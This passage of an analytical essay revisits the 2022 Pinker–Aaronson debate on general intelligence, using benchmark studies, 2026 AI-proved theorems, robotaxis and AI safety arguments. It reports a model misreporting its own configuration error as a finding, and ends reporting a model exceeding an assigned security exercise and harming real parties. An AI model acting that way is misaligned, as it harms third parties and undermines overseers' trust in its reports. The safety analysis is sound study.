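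In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham found a second pattern in benchmark scores after accounting for the general component. This pattern set Anthropic's Claude models apart, which were unusually good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and images. Burnham also asked whether the general component exists because skills carry over between tasks or because developers try to improve on all the benchmarks at once. The same ambiguity affects the earlier studies.

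The best models of 2026 still differ in ways that an overall score doesn't capture. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable's 167. A programmer and a mathematician could therefore reasonably disagree about which model is more capable, even though Astra's overall score is higher.

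Two points is also about the smallest gap the index can measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October, Fable 5.1 scored 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Astra was tied for first place with Claude Opus 5.5. When the leading models are this close, their overall scores do little to distinguish them, and their particular strengths stand out. Similarly, correlations between mental tests were weaker among Guilford's university students because their overall abilities were close. The general component is most useful for comparing models that are far apart, such as GPT-2 and GPT-4.

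In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their measure gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, taken from the same catalogue of human abilities that Ilić and Gignac had used. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5's scores were very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

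The ordinary average of the ten scores makes GPT-5 look a little over halfway to AGI, which may be misleading. A person who had every other ability but could not remember anything from the day before would be hard to employ in most jobs. GPT-5 would score zero on the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article mentions a gentler penalty for uneven profiles, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%.

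Hendrycks and colleagues' choice of abilities makes sense for comparing machines with people, because the catalogue lists what people can do. But it shouldn't be taken to describe how machine abilities relate to each other. Ilić and Gignac tried four of its categories on 591 models and found that they didn't fit. Richardson's point about shared design would lead us to expect this, since psychologists built the catalogue from differences between people.

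### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that any such total is arbitrary. They reject what they call the linear model, in which AI advances along a single scale from narrow programs, past the human level, to superintelligence. They define intelligence much as Pinker does, and add that it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments it can handle. But nobody has a principled way to list and weigh the many possible goals and environments. They write that one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula would give a very different answer. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, because its results depend on the choice of reference machine.

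Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a dolphin that judged us by our echolocation would think we were unintelligent. They call the human pattern of strengths "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect from AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence is far better than people at some things and worse at others, and it sometimes makes mistakes that hardly any person would make, even in a subject where it excels. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant" systems. Schneider warns that people who wait for AI to become humanlike before they worry about superintelligence may miss its arrival.

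This affects the arguments on both sides of the 2022 debate. Programs that label images can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, and critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that image classifiers respond consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see. Optical illusions also fool people reliably, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. The same reasoning weakens Marcus and Davis's argument from GPT-3's blunders. Like Pinker, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally wary of inferring broad ability from a model's high IQ score.

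Their argument is convincing about single tests but goes too far about scales. They write that the more weakly abilities correlate, the more information is lost by reducing intelligence to one dimension. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human skills are largely separate, which fits poorly with a century of positive correlations. Their other evidence, the uneven talents of animals, is stronger. They don't discuss the studies of language models, where the correlations are strong. When tests correlate at around 0.7, most sensible ways of weighting them give roughly the same ranking of a large and varied group of models.

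The weights affect which of two systems ranks higher only when each is better than the other at something. A model that scores 90 in law and 80 in mathematics ranks above one that scores 60 and 50 under any weighting. But a model that scores 90 and 50 ties with one that scores 60 and 80 if the subjects count equally, and otherwise the ranking depends on which subject counts more. Comparing a language model with a dolphin is like the second case, while comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4 is much closer to the first.

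Superintelligence as Bostrom defined it doesn't require a principled scale of intelligence. A machine that beat the best humans in practically every field would score higher than them on practically any weighting of abilities, so people could recognize it without calculating its intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is less likely than one with superhuman strengths and lasting gaps, because people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines have a different architecture. Pinker made much the same forecast in 2023. The forecast is reasonable, but the difference in architecture is only a reason to expect uneven progress, not to expect that a machine's weakest ability will stay below human level.

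### Tests on real work

Epoch AI tested how well its benchmark scores predict performance on ordinary work by giving models its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders checked the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks. Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had similar scores on the benchmark index, both met 65% of the requirements on average.

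The following month, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two also roughly tie on the index. None of the six models in this round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

This is a problem for treating the index as a measure of general ability, which should show up in general office work. One possible explanation is that OpenAI trained its models for benchmarks more than Anthropic did. Another is that the tests require different kinds of skill. Hong and colleagues had found in October that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. Public benchmarks mostly contain clearly defined tasks because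 those are easy to mark.

The gap may also be partly chance. In a test with 11 tasks, a model can lead by 16 points overall by doing 60 points better on only three of them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which also tries to measure valuable work, put the same two models in the opposite order. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although it found Astra bad at software engineering. The two models are good at different jobs, so neither Fable's lead on Epoch's tasks nor Astra's lead on GDPx shows that one is the more capable worker in general.

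Both tests cover the best models, which are so close together that a general factor would be hard to see even if it were strong. A more informative test would be whether models from several years rank in the same order on unpublished work as on public benchmarks. If the two rankings matched closely, training for benchmarks could explain only a small part of the general factor.

The mistakes fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description well. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then it reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A person who could write the code for such an experiment would usually notice that they had caused the missing answers themselves. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick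 with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He uses "AGI" to mean an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people. He thinks Fable 5.2 often reaches that level but still falls well short in important parts of many tasks. He writes that the gaps are harder to describe now because they are no longer simple errors.

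Abilities can rise together and still produce an uneven profile like this one. Tasks differ in how much skill they require, so a model that is improving at all of them will master some long before others, and can still fail at most. Epoch had to remove one task, making a basic chart, from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch's staff have since handed part of that task to AI.

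## Which expectations stated in 2022 can now be checked?

In the essay that Aaronson published in June 2022, Pinker wrote that "no one is using GPT-3 to answer their email" or to write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well the program can spoof one. Epoch's staff now use AI for ordinary office work.

Only a few of Pinker's and Aaronson's remarks are definite enough to check, because they wrote mostly about concepts and neither made a formal bet. Some of these remarks bear on whether general intelligence is real. Others are only about how long a particular machine would take to build, and someone can be badly wrong about that without being wrong about the concept.

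### Email, articles and legal briefs

Pinker was wrong about email even at the time. The start-up OthersideAI had been using GPT-3 since 2020 to turn bullet points into finished emails, and OpenAI said in March 2021 that the model was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications. But few people outside the technology industry had used GPT-3 by 2022, so his remark was fair as a loose description of everyday life.

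ChatGPT came out five months after Pinker's essay. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The brief was roughly what Pinker meant by a spoof, although the lawyers thought it was genuine.

By 2026 AI systems were writing research articles, and OpenAI released hundreds of them on 6 October. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked towards proving for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported that she found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and that she asked OpenAI's Astra model to piece together some of the paper's claims.

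Pinker wrote that GPT-3 wasn't set up to handle people's intentions because that would require deep thought about how to represent them, and such thought had gone out of fashion in AI. Developers mostly skipped that step and trained models further on people's judgements of their answers, as OpenAI had already done with InstructGPT. The models learned to do what users asked well enough to be useful at work. This counts against Pinker's view of what engineers needed to do, but it doesn't show whether general intelligence is one thing or many.

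Pinker also doubted that every larger GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the previous one, though he conceded that it might. GPT-4 got the old prompts right, so his doubt was wrong for the first model it applied to. He had said beforehand that such a success wouldn't show the models were approaching AGI, so by his own account it didn't test the concept.

### Better and better gadgets

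Pinker's main forecast was that there would be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". The word "gadget" could cover any machine, so we can check the forecast only if we take it to mean that the best system for each job will be one that engineers built for that job.

On this reading, the expectation has held up poorly for text, code and mathematics. The Claude models behind several of this autumn's most famous proofs belong to a family that people also use for programming and office work. The same is true of Astra, which Moshkovitz consulted about an advanced proof in complexity theory.

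The best candidate for a purpose-built gadget in this area is a research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence. The company combined it with an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much of the proof came from the system and how much from the model. Even if the system contributed a lot, nobody had designed the model for that one problem.

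Pinker thought a technique that works for one task is often useless for another, but one broad type of network now supports a great many tasks. Of all his expectations, this one bears most directly on the concept of superintelligence. His expectations about tasks in the physical world have held up much better.

### Driving

In July 2022 Pinker told Aaronson that AI was apparently still "years if not decades away" from driving better than people. He used driving as an example of how hard even one task can be.

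Aaronson thought self-driving cars were closer. As he understood the incomplete data, the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already very nearly as safe as human drivers, at least as a taxi service in a city that engineers had mapped in detail. He expected the onboard computers to shrink quickly. He thought the obstacle would be regulators and public opinion. Even if self-driving cars killed a tenth as many people per mile as human drivers, the deaths they caused would be strange and frightening, such as when a car mistook the pattern on a pedestrian's shirt for a green light.

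A reader called Edmond replied that people may reasonably prefer a somewhat larger risk of dying from human error to a smaller risk of dying from a machine's stupid mistake. Aaronson asked whether people with the opposite preference would be free to act on it. Another reader, Ben Standeven, pointed out that a self-driving car also puts everybody else on the road at risk, so the choice can't be purely private. Aaronson said he hoped voters would then decide, instead of regulators who assumed they knew what the public wanted.

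By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company analysed over 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. That is a five- to sixfold reduction, not far from Aaronson's hypothetical factor of ten, but he was talking about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over the distance Waymo analysed, which is too few to establish a tenfold difference.

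Waymo's cars still couldn't handle some freeway situations. That same month, on 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets. Carscoops (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

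Pinker's "years if not decades" covers almost any outcome, including one within four years. Aaronson was closer on timing, since he specified a taxi service in a mapped city, which is roughly where self-driving cars now do better than people. They haven't surpassed people at driving in general. An ordinary driver can cope with an unfamiliar town and usually understands what a police car parked across the lanes means. Aaronson was right that the failures would look strange, but California acted because the cars had malfunctioned, not because of the public squeamishness he was worried about.

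Pinker's conceptual point, that progress in driving comes from work on that particular problem, has held up fairly well. Waymo's lead is the result of well over a decade of work on driving, and nobody has produced a robotaxi by simply having a chatbot drive.

### Cancer

Pinker's other example was that training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures won't cure cancer. This claim can't be tested as stated, because that many examples don't exist. Half a trillion is about sixty times the number of people alive, so there would be too few examples even if every person had a different disease.

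Pinker presumably meant that predicting the next item in a huge collection works for language because the collection exists, and won't work where people don't already have the answers. That is true of the method he described, but the same objection would apply to open problems in mathematics, and AI systems have solved many of those even though their training data contained no solutions. They could do this because a model can check an attempted proof and try again without waiting for patients to respond. The difficulty with cancer may lie more in that wait than in the lack of a special mechanism for oncology, which would make a cure a question of timing. Cancer remains uncured, so Pinker has not been shown wrong on this example.

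### What Aaronson expected to learn by 2030

In his June response, Aaronson forecast that by the end of the decade we would know vastly more about what language models can do, as developers scaled and adjusted them. He wrote that we would find out the answers to several questions, though he did not say the answers would be yes: whether the models form good representations of the world and of themselves, whether they can reject absurd premises and avoid contradicting themselves, and whether they can produce original proofs and scientific hypotheses.

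The question about proofs was settled more than three years early, and the answer is yes. The questions about premises and contradictions may never be settled, because a model can reject a thousand absurd premises and accept the next one, and how often it does so depends on who is asking and how. Models are clearly much better at this than GPT-3, which accepted almost any premise.

The machine-checked proofs are weaker evidence of consistency than they might seem. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can contradict itself many times on the way to a proof and still end up with a flawless one. Moshkovitz's paper is better evidence of what happens without a checker. She found much of it unclear and thought the citations were often irrelevant, although the theorem had a certificate.

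As for scientific hypotheses, the most striking results so far are about mathematics and computation. When news broke of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a reader of Aaronson's blog signing as Mediocre Joe asked whether the machines could now work on curing some diseases and designing a workable fusion reactor, since the hypothesis "ain't going to pay the bills".

### The proofs of 2026

Later in the June 2022 thread, Aaronson gave three examples of what would convince him that the future belonged more to AIs than to humans: AIs proving the Riemann hypothesis, designing new fusion reactors from a vague verbal description, and writing literary masterpieces by the thousand. AIs have since done the first.

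| Date in 2026 | Result | Source of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Fluids can reach infinite speeds in the Navier–Stokes equations, given a smooth outside force | OpenAI |
| 6 October | The Unique Games Conjecture and hundreds of other results | OpenAI |
| Early November | The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence, with an Anthropic model |
| 20 November | The same for Navier–Stokes without any outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with AI |
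| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP | Anthropic, then OpenAI later the same day |
| 24 November | The exact exponent for multiplying matrices | OpenAI |

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number *x*, about 1 in every ln(*x*) whole numbers is prime. Adding up 1/ln(*x*) for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes, about 130 more than the actual 78,498. Roughly, the hypothesis says that this gap never gets much bigger than the square root of the number where the count stops, which for a million is 1,000.

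Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the AI's explanation of the proof runs to over 250,000 pages. Reading it at a hundred pages a day would take nearly seven years.

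Nobody had to read the proof to establish that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, describes the checks. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, where specialists had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same raw proof. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, not an easier one with the same name. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the raw proof.

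On the first day, Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that bugs in Lean had once allowed people to prove that 0 = 1, and that a motivated AI could exploit such a bug. He bet that the proof would stand anyway, because several AI results without Lean certificates had turned out to be wrong, but no result with a certificate had. The checks address his worry because two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, and all the checkers worked on a copy of the proof that couldn't run any code of its own.

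The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the famous question is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find a case where this happens. That case needs a smooth outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge's later result, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026), is stronger because it needs no such force.

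Aaronson's own conjecture, posed with Ambainis in 2009, is about formulas that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1 by adding and multiplying. A bit's influence is the average change in the result when that bit flips. In a vote among three people, for instance, changing one vote changes the outcome whenever the other two disagree, which is half the time. According to the conjecture, if the formula's value varies a reasonable amount, at least one bit must have a fair amount of influence. That amount depends on the formula's degree *d*, the largest number of bits it multiplies together, but not on the length of the string. The new proof shows that it is at least about 1/*d*⁶.

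This matters for quantum computers because, when a quantum algorithm looks at its input *T* times, the chance that it answers yes is a formula of this kind, of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can imitate the algorithm by looking at the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the answer is nearly certain. For yes-or-no questions on most inputs, it will therefore need to look more times than the quantum computer, but not astronomically more.

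People have already digested this proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) organise it into four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* and connect each to earlier work. They used Anthropic's public models while doing so. Aaronson said he felt satisfied, awestruck, disappointed and fatigued. He thought humans would very likely have found a proof themselves given some more years.

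### How original are the proofs?

Some of the AI systems' mathematical answers contradicted what experts expected. This is evidence against the idea that the systems were recombining what mathematicians had already written, which someone who agrees with Pinker that they extrapolate text might suspect. For example, the time it takes to multiply two *n* by *n* tables of numbers grows as *n* to some power, and Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the lowest possible power was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he reports OpenAI's proof that it is exactly 9/4. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 rather than 4, even with the best possible method. OpenAI's October release also settled a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

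The methods also surprised people. Moshkovitz described the central construction in the Unique Games proof as "some alien craziness", unlike the two codes she would have expected to see.

The human contribution is harder to assess. Häggström credits Alpöge with judicious and patient prompting, and Alpöge's own announcement, which Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes, says that he discovered the proof "working with Claude". Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a human idea may have been behind one of the year's main results. But it would take a lot of such cases to account for several hundred results. (Aaronson counted 372 in October's release, and Häggström gives 722 manuscripts.)

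Aaronson's example is a useful test because he named it in advance. Problems picked out after AI has solved them may just be the ones that were easy for a machine. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, makes this point. Yudkowsky says that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named as a warning sign, and that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

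The result is mixed evidence in the conceptual dispute. It supports Aaronson's sense of "coherent", because people recognised the achievement within a day and agreed about what it was. The hypothesis was also one of the seven tasks he offered in July 2022 as a test of superintelligence, three of which would be enough to pass. Pinker can reply that proving theorems is a single kind of problem. This reply has some force, but it is weakened by the fact that the same models also write software.

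### Fusion reactors and masterpieces

Aaronson's other two cases remain unmet. No power station runs on fusion, and no AI has produced a new reactor design that engineers have shown to work. A model can write a document that looks like such a design, but people can only test it by running simulations they trust and eventually building the reactor, which takes years and a lot of money.

The literary test fails for a different reason. AI systems can produce thousands of novels, but critics don't treat any of them as masterpieces. Nobody has run a test as thorough as the blind jury Aaronson proposed for his simulated Jane Austen, and literary juries disagree even about books written by people.

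This pattern fits Yudkowsky's view that the new methods should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A proof checker can show whether a proof is correct within hours or days, testing a reactor takes years, and there may never be a definite test of a novel. If testability explains the pattern, fusion mainly needs time and better simulation, while literature may need a different kind of training. That would support Pinker somewhat, because the method would work for a large class of problems but not for all of them.

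Aaronson's idea of getting a top computer science paper at the click of a button has almost literally come true. He thought any of the October results he picked out could have been the result of the year in its area. He wrote that by late November the companies had stopped issuing press releases and were just uploading the papers.

### Does the future belong more to the AIs?

Aaronson's claim was conditional on all three examples, and he admitted that he had no knockdown argument for it. One of the three has been met, which neither refutes nor confirms the claim.

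In his thought experiment about sped-up geniuses, Aaronson gave people the role of understanding and carrying out the AIs' ideas. People in his own field are already close to that role. On 24 November 2026, he had friends and colleagues over for dinner, and they waited with their phones and a laptop to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would upload next. A researcher had just used AI to prove a result about quantum proofs that would have been among the best in complexity theory in 2025, and Aaronson had to remind himself that it had happened.

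People still decide what to do with these systems. If mathematicians have lost control over the future of mathematics, a few companies have it for now. OpenAI released its October results on the recommendation of a group of distinguished mathematicians, and Physical Superintelligence told Aaronson about the proof of his conjecture weeks before allowing him to mention it.

Outside mathematics, the change is much smaller. Barak predicted this in the June thread. He doubted that machines better at proving theorems would change how humanity sees itself, because most people have never heard of Terence Tao and don't measure their worth against him. Aaronson guessed that plumbers and nurses would be among the last people still employed. A few days before the Riemann proof, Moshkovitz said they should still fix a water leak in their house after Aaronson told her that many of the smartest people he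 knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months.

### What the two men have said since

In his June 2022 response, Aaronson described two ways to react to something new that is growing fast. In February 2020, serious people looked for the flaw in any argument that a virus was about to transform the world, because the conclusion seemed absurd. In March, they accepted the extrapolation and wished they had started preparing earlier. Aaronson thought the February attitude was often better, as it had been with the Y2K computer bug, and he placed his own view of AI at around 26 February.

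Aaronson was still fairly measured in September 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes his account of using GPT-5 for help with a proof. Its first answer was wrong, but he explained why, and after a few rounds it produced something useful. He concluded that AI could get a researcher unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper. OpenAI's October release came about a year later.

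In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Aaronson reported the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which specialists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check. The next day he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He said the past week was very much how he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity, and he hoped it would be a singularity only for hard mathematics. He told readers they could love or despise the AI companies, but asked them not to deny what was happening.

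His post about the Riemann hypothesis also refers to the 2022 debate. He had introduced that debate by asking whether to dismiss language models as mere "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 for programs that string words together without understanding them. He mentioned the parrots in the new post's title as a joke, but many people on social media took it seriously and scolded him for belittling the models.

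Pinker has spent this autumn arguing mostly about whether AI is dangerous. In September, Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and replied with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In its subtitle, he grants that the dangers of AI are real but suggests that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. According to Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Pinker said that face-to-face debates are confrontational and a poor way to find the truth, and that he had contributed reasonable arguments for why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander agreed about debates but called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

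Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November, three days after the Riemann proof, in a long Quillette essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Its subtitle lists intelligence first among its topics and the difference between AI safety and AI doom last. Four days later he was the guest on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026). In his introduction, Shermer asked, among other things, what "superintelligence" actually means.

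## Does AI safety depend on having a definition of intelligence?

Pinker cares what "superintelligence" means partly because he thinks people with a muddled idea of it will guard against the wrong dangers. In the reply that Aaronson published in June 2022, Pinker wrote that he was all for safety, but he doubted that the talent going into it would make anyone safer if the work began by treating intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff".

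Pinker argued that if intelligence is a mechanism, the real dangers are those of particular systems. A system that replaces workers may cause mass unemployment, one that sorts people by their data may sort them unfairly, and somebody may use one that fools people for malicious ends. He expected as many hazards as there are AI systems. He suspected each would need its own "policies and patches", as falls, fires and drownings do, and wondered whether an abstract theory of AI safety, which Aaronson had just joined OpenAI to work on, would help with any of them.

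### Falls, fires and drownings

People can install handrails and smoke alarms without a general theory of accidents. But falls and fires need separate remedies because they have separate causes, whereas hazards from AI may share a cause. The same language model can now screen job applications, write persuasive messages and do a clerk's work, so one fault in the model can cause trouble in all three. A household fuse is a better comparison. An electrician can fit one without knowing how a toaster works, and it protects against faults in toasters, lamps and heaters because they all draw current from the same wiring.

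Pinker's conclusion therefore depends on his forecast that AI would consist of separate gadgets, which has held up poorly for text and code. The conclusion doesn't follow just from intelligence being a mechanism, since one mechanism can have many uses.

A reader called Leo, who mostly sided with Pinker, feared that talk of AGI would distract people from making companies check their algorithms before release. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has used Facebook's algorithms, which polarised voters while maximising clicks, as an example of how badly AI can go wrong. Leo thought this was like blaming carbon for global heating and letting the fossil-fuel companies off. He blamed the engineers and their employers, who he said hadn't thought through what they were doing, probably because they were in a hurry to make money.

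Aaronson agreed completely about the companies. He thought GPT-3 and DALL-E had finally connected such problems to the long-term ones, because scientists could now think about far-future risks while experimenting on existing systems.

### A danger that needs no name

The main difficulty for Pinker's view is a system Aryeh Englander imagined that matches the best humans at planning, research, engineering and manipulating people, and can copy itself millions of times. Englander considered these abilities sufficient for the kind of system that worries safety researchers, but expected that a system lacking several of them could still be dangerous. He asked whether Pinker and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who also doubts that AGI is a coherent concept, thought such systems were impossible or very unlikely. He had never seen them say so, and if they didn't think so, the coherence of "AGI"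 seemed irrelevant to him.

Even if Pinker described Englander's system as four gadgets in one box, it would be just as dangerous. Skills that have nothing in common can still be combined to do harm, as when a planner, a locksmith and a getaway driver rob a bank together.

In his answer to Englander, Aaronson said Pinker was "definitely, absolutely, unquestionably" telling people not to worry about these scenarios, not just correcting their vocabulary. But whenever Aaronson and Pinker discussed it, they ended up partly arguing about words. Aaronson had already told another reader that he didn't understand how analyzing the word "superintelligence" could lead anyone to conclude that machines outperforming people in nearly every domain were nothing to worry about.

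Pinker's best reply is that people could build such a system but won't, because it would be too hard and not useful enough. This forecast could be wrong. Aaronson argued that even a 20% chance of AI progress continuing until machines outdo humans in nearly all domains would more than justify the effort of worrying about it. He offered the 20% as an illustration, and allowed that climate change, nuclear war or the end of cheap energy might stop progress first. But he objected to an "isolated demand for rigor", in which people worried about AI have to prove their case and those who expect stagnation don't.

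People reason this way when they insure their houses against fires, which are far less likely than one in five. But insurance pays out if the house burns down, whereas safety research might achieve nothing. Pinker complained that research based on a confused idea wouldn't make anyone safer. Arguing that the danger is more probable doesn't answer him unless someone also shows that the research could work.

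Davis called the idea of intelligence as a single quantity an error, "and not an innocuous one". He didn't say how it would affect safety work, but it could lead to two mistakes. Someone who believed it might assume that a model with a mediocre overall score was safe, although it was unusually good at one dangerous thing. They might also assume that a model that proves great theorems could organise a coup. Both mistakes are reasons for separate tests, and Englander's list already treats abilities separately.

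Aaronson believed people could start thinking about AI safety without precise definitions of "intelligence" or "safety." People who demanded such definitions first reminded him of beginning graduate students. He said real research is more likely to end with clear definitions than to start with them.

People built thermometers for some two hundred years before Kelvin defined an absolute scale of temperature, and they were measuring something real. But phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, didn't exist. We can't use Aaronson's rule of thumb to determine whether intelligence is more like temperature or phlogiston. Still, chemists who believed in phlogiston could put out fires, so people can sometimes control a danger without having the right concept of it.

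### Better than people at each separate job

Aaronson also accepted, for the sake of argument, Pinker's picture of AI systems as narrow. He supposed that every AI has a limited goal, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, making a blockbuster romantic comedy, or writing a popular book about cognitive science full of jokes and pop-culture references, much like Pinker's own. He also supposed that for any such goal, an AI with enough training data would do better than the best humans by almost anyone's estimation.

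Aaronson pictured human abilities as the layers of an onion. He thought people are used to machines that beat them at lifting and arithmetic, and don't feel threatened, because these abilities are only the outer layers. He asked what happens when no layers are left. People could still hold chess tournaments, write poetry and prove theorems, but only as a hobby. They could make some decisions just because they wanted to make them themselves. He would choose this over enslavement or annihilation, but he compared it to living in a giant preschool or retirement home run by AI.

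He concluded that this was reason enough to work on theoretical foundations for keeping AIs to something like Asimov's laws, the rules in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that forbid robots to harm people. His conclusion doesn't quite follow, because every machine in the scenario does the job someone gave it. People end up with nothing useful to do, which is an extreme form of mass unemployment, the first hazard on Pinker's list.

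But the scenario also shows a weakness in dealing with hazards one at a time. When a machine replaces translators, a sensible policy is to help them retrain, perhaps as accountants, but that works only as long as someone still needs accountants. Each policy relies on there being other jobs for the people it helps, so policies that would each work alone could fail if they were all needed at once. In July, Aaronson made a related point about airplanes and smartphones, writing that we can regard them as mere tools because there are still so many things that we can do and they can't.

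### Harm from a narrow goal

Pinker especially disliked the standard worry that an AGI given a single "preposterously generic" goal, such as curing cancer or making people happy, would cause collateral damage. He also saw no reason for an intelligent tool to develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

Aaronson replied that an AI would be dangerous even without any such lust if its idea of how the world should be differed from ours and it had the power to act on it. Humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, he wrote, mostly because the animals were in the way or people didn't care enough to protect them. John Lawrence Aspden added that nearly any goal is easier to achieve for someone who controls their surroundings. Even an altruist who wanted to end world poverty would find it easier as an unchallengeable dictator.

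They also disagreed about whether anyone would build an AI with such open-ended goals. Aaronson asked how confident Pinker could be that no organisation ever would, given how long the future is. Mateus Araújo thought a company would probably tell its AI to raise the share price. Boaz Barak expected people to work with machines on specific tasks rather than hand over "the keys to everything" with a request to make people happy.

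Barak's description fits most uses of AI agents in 2026, but agents given narrow tasks have still caused collateral damage. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assigned exercise in nine of 43 runs of a British government security test, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents a few days before the British report. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, including their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

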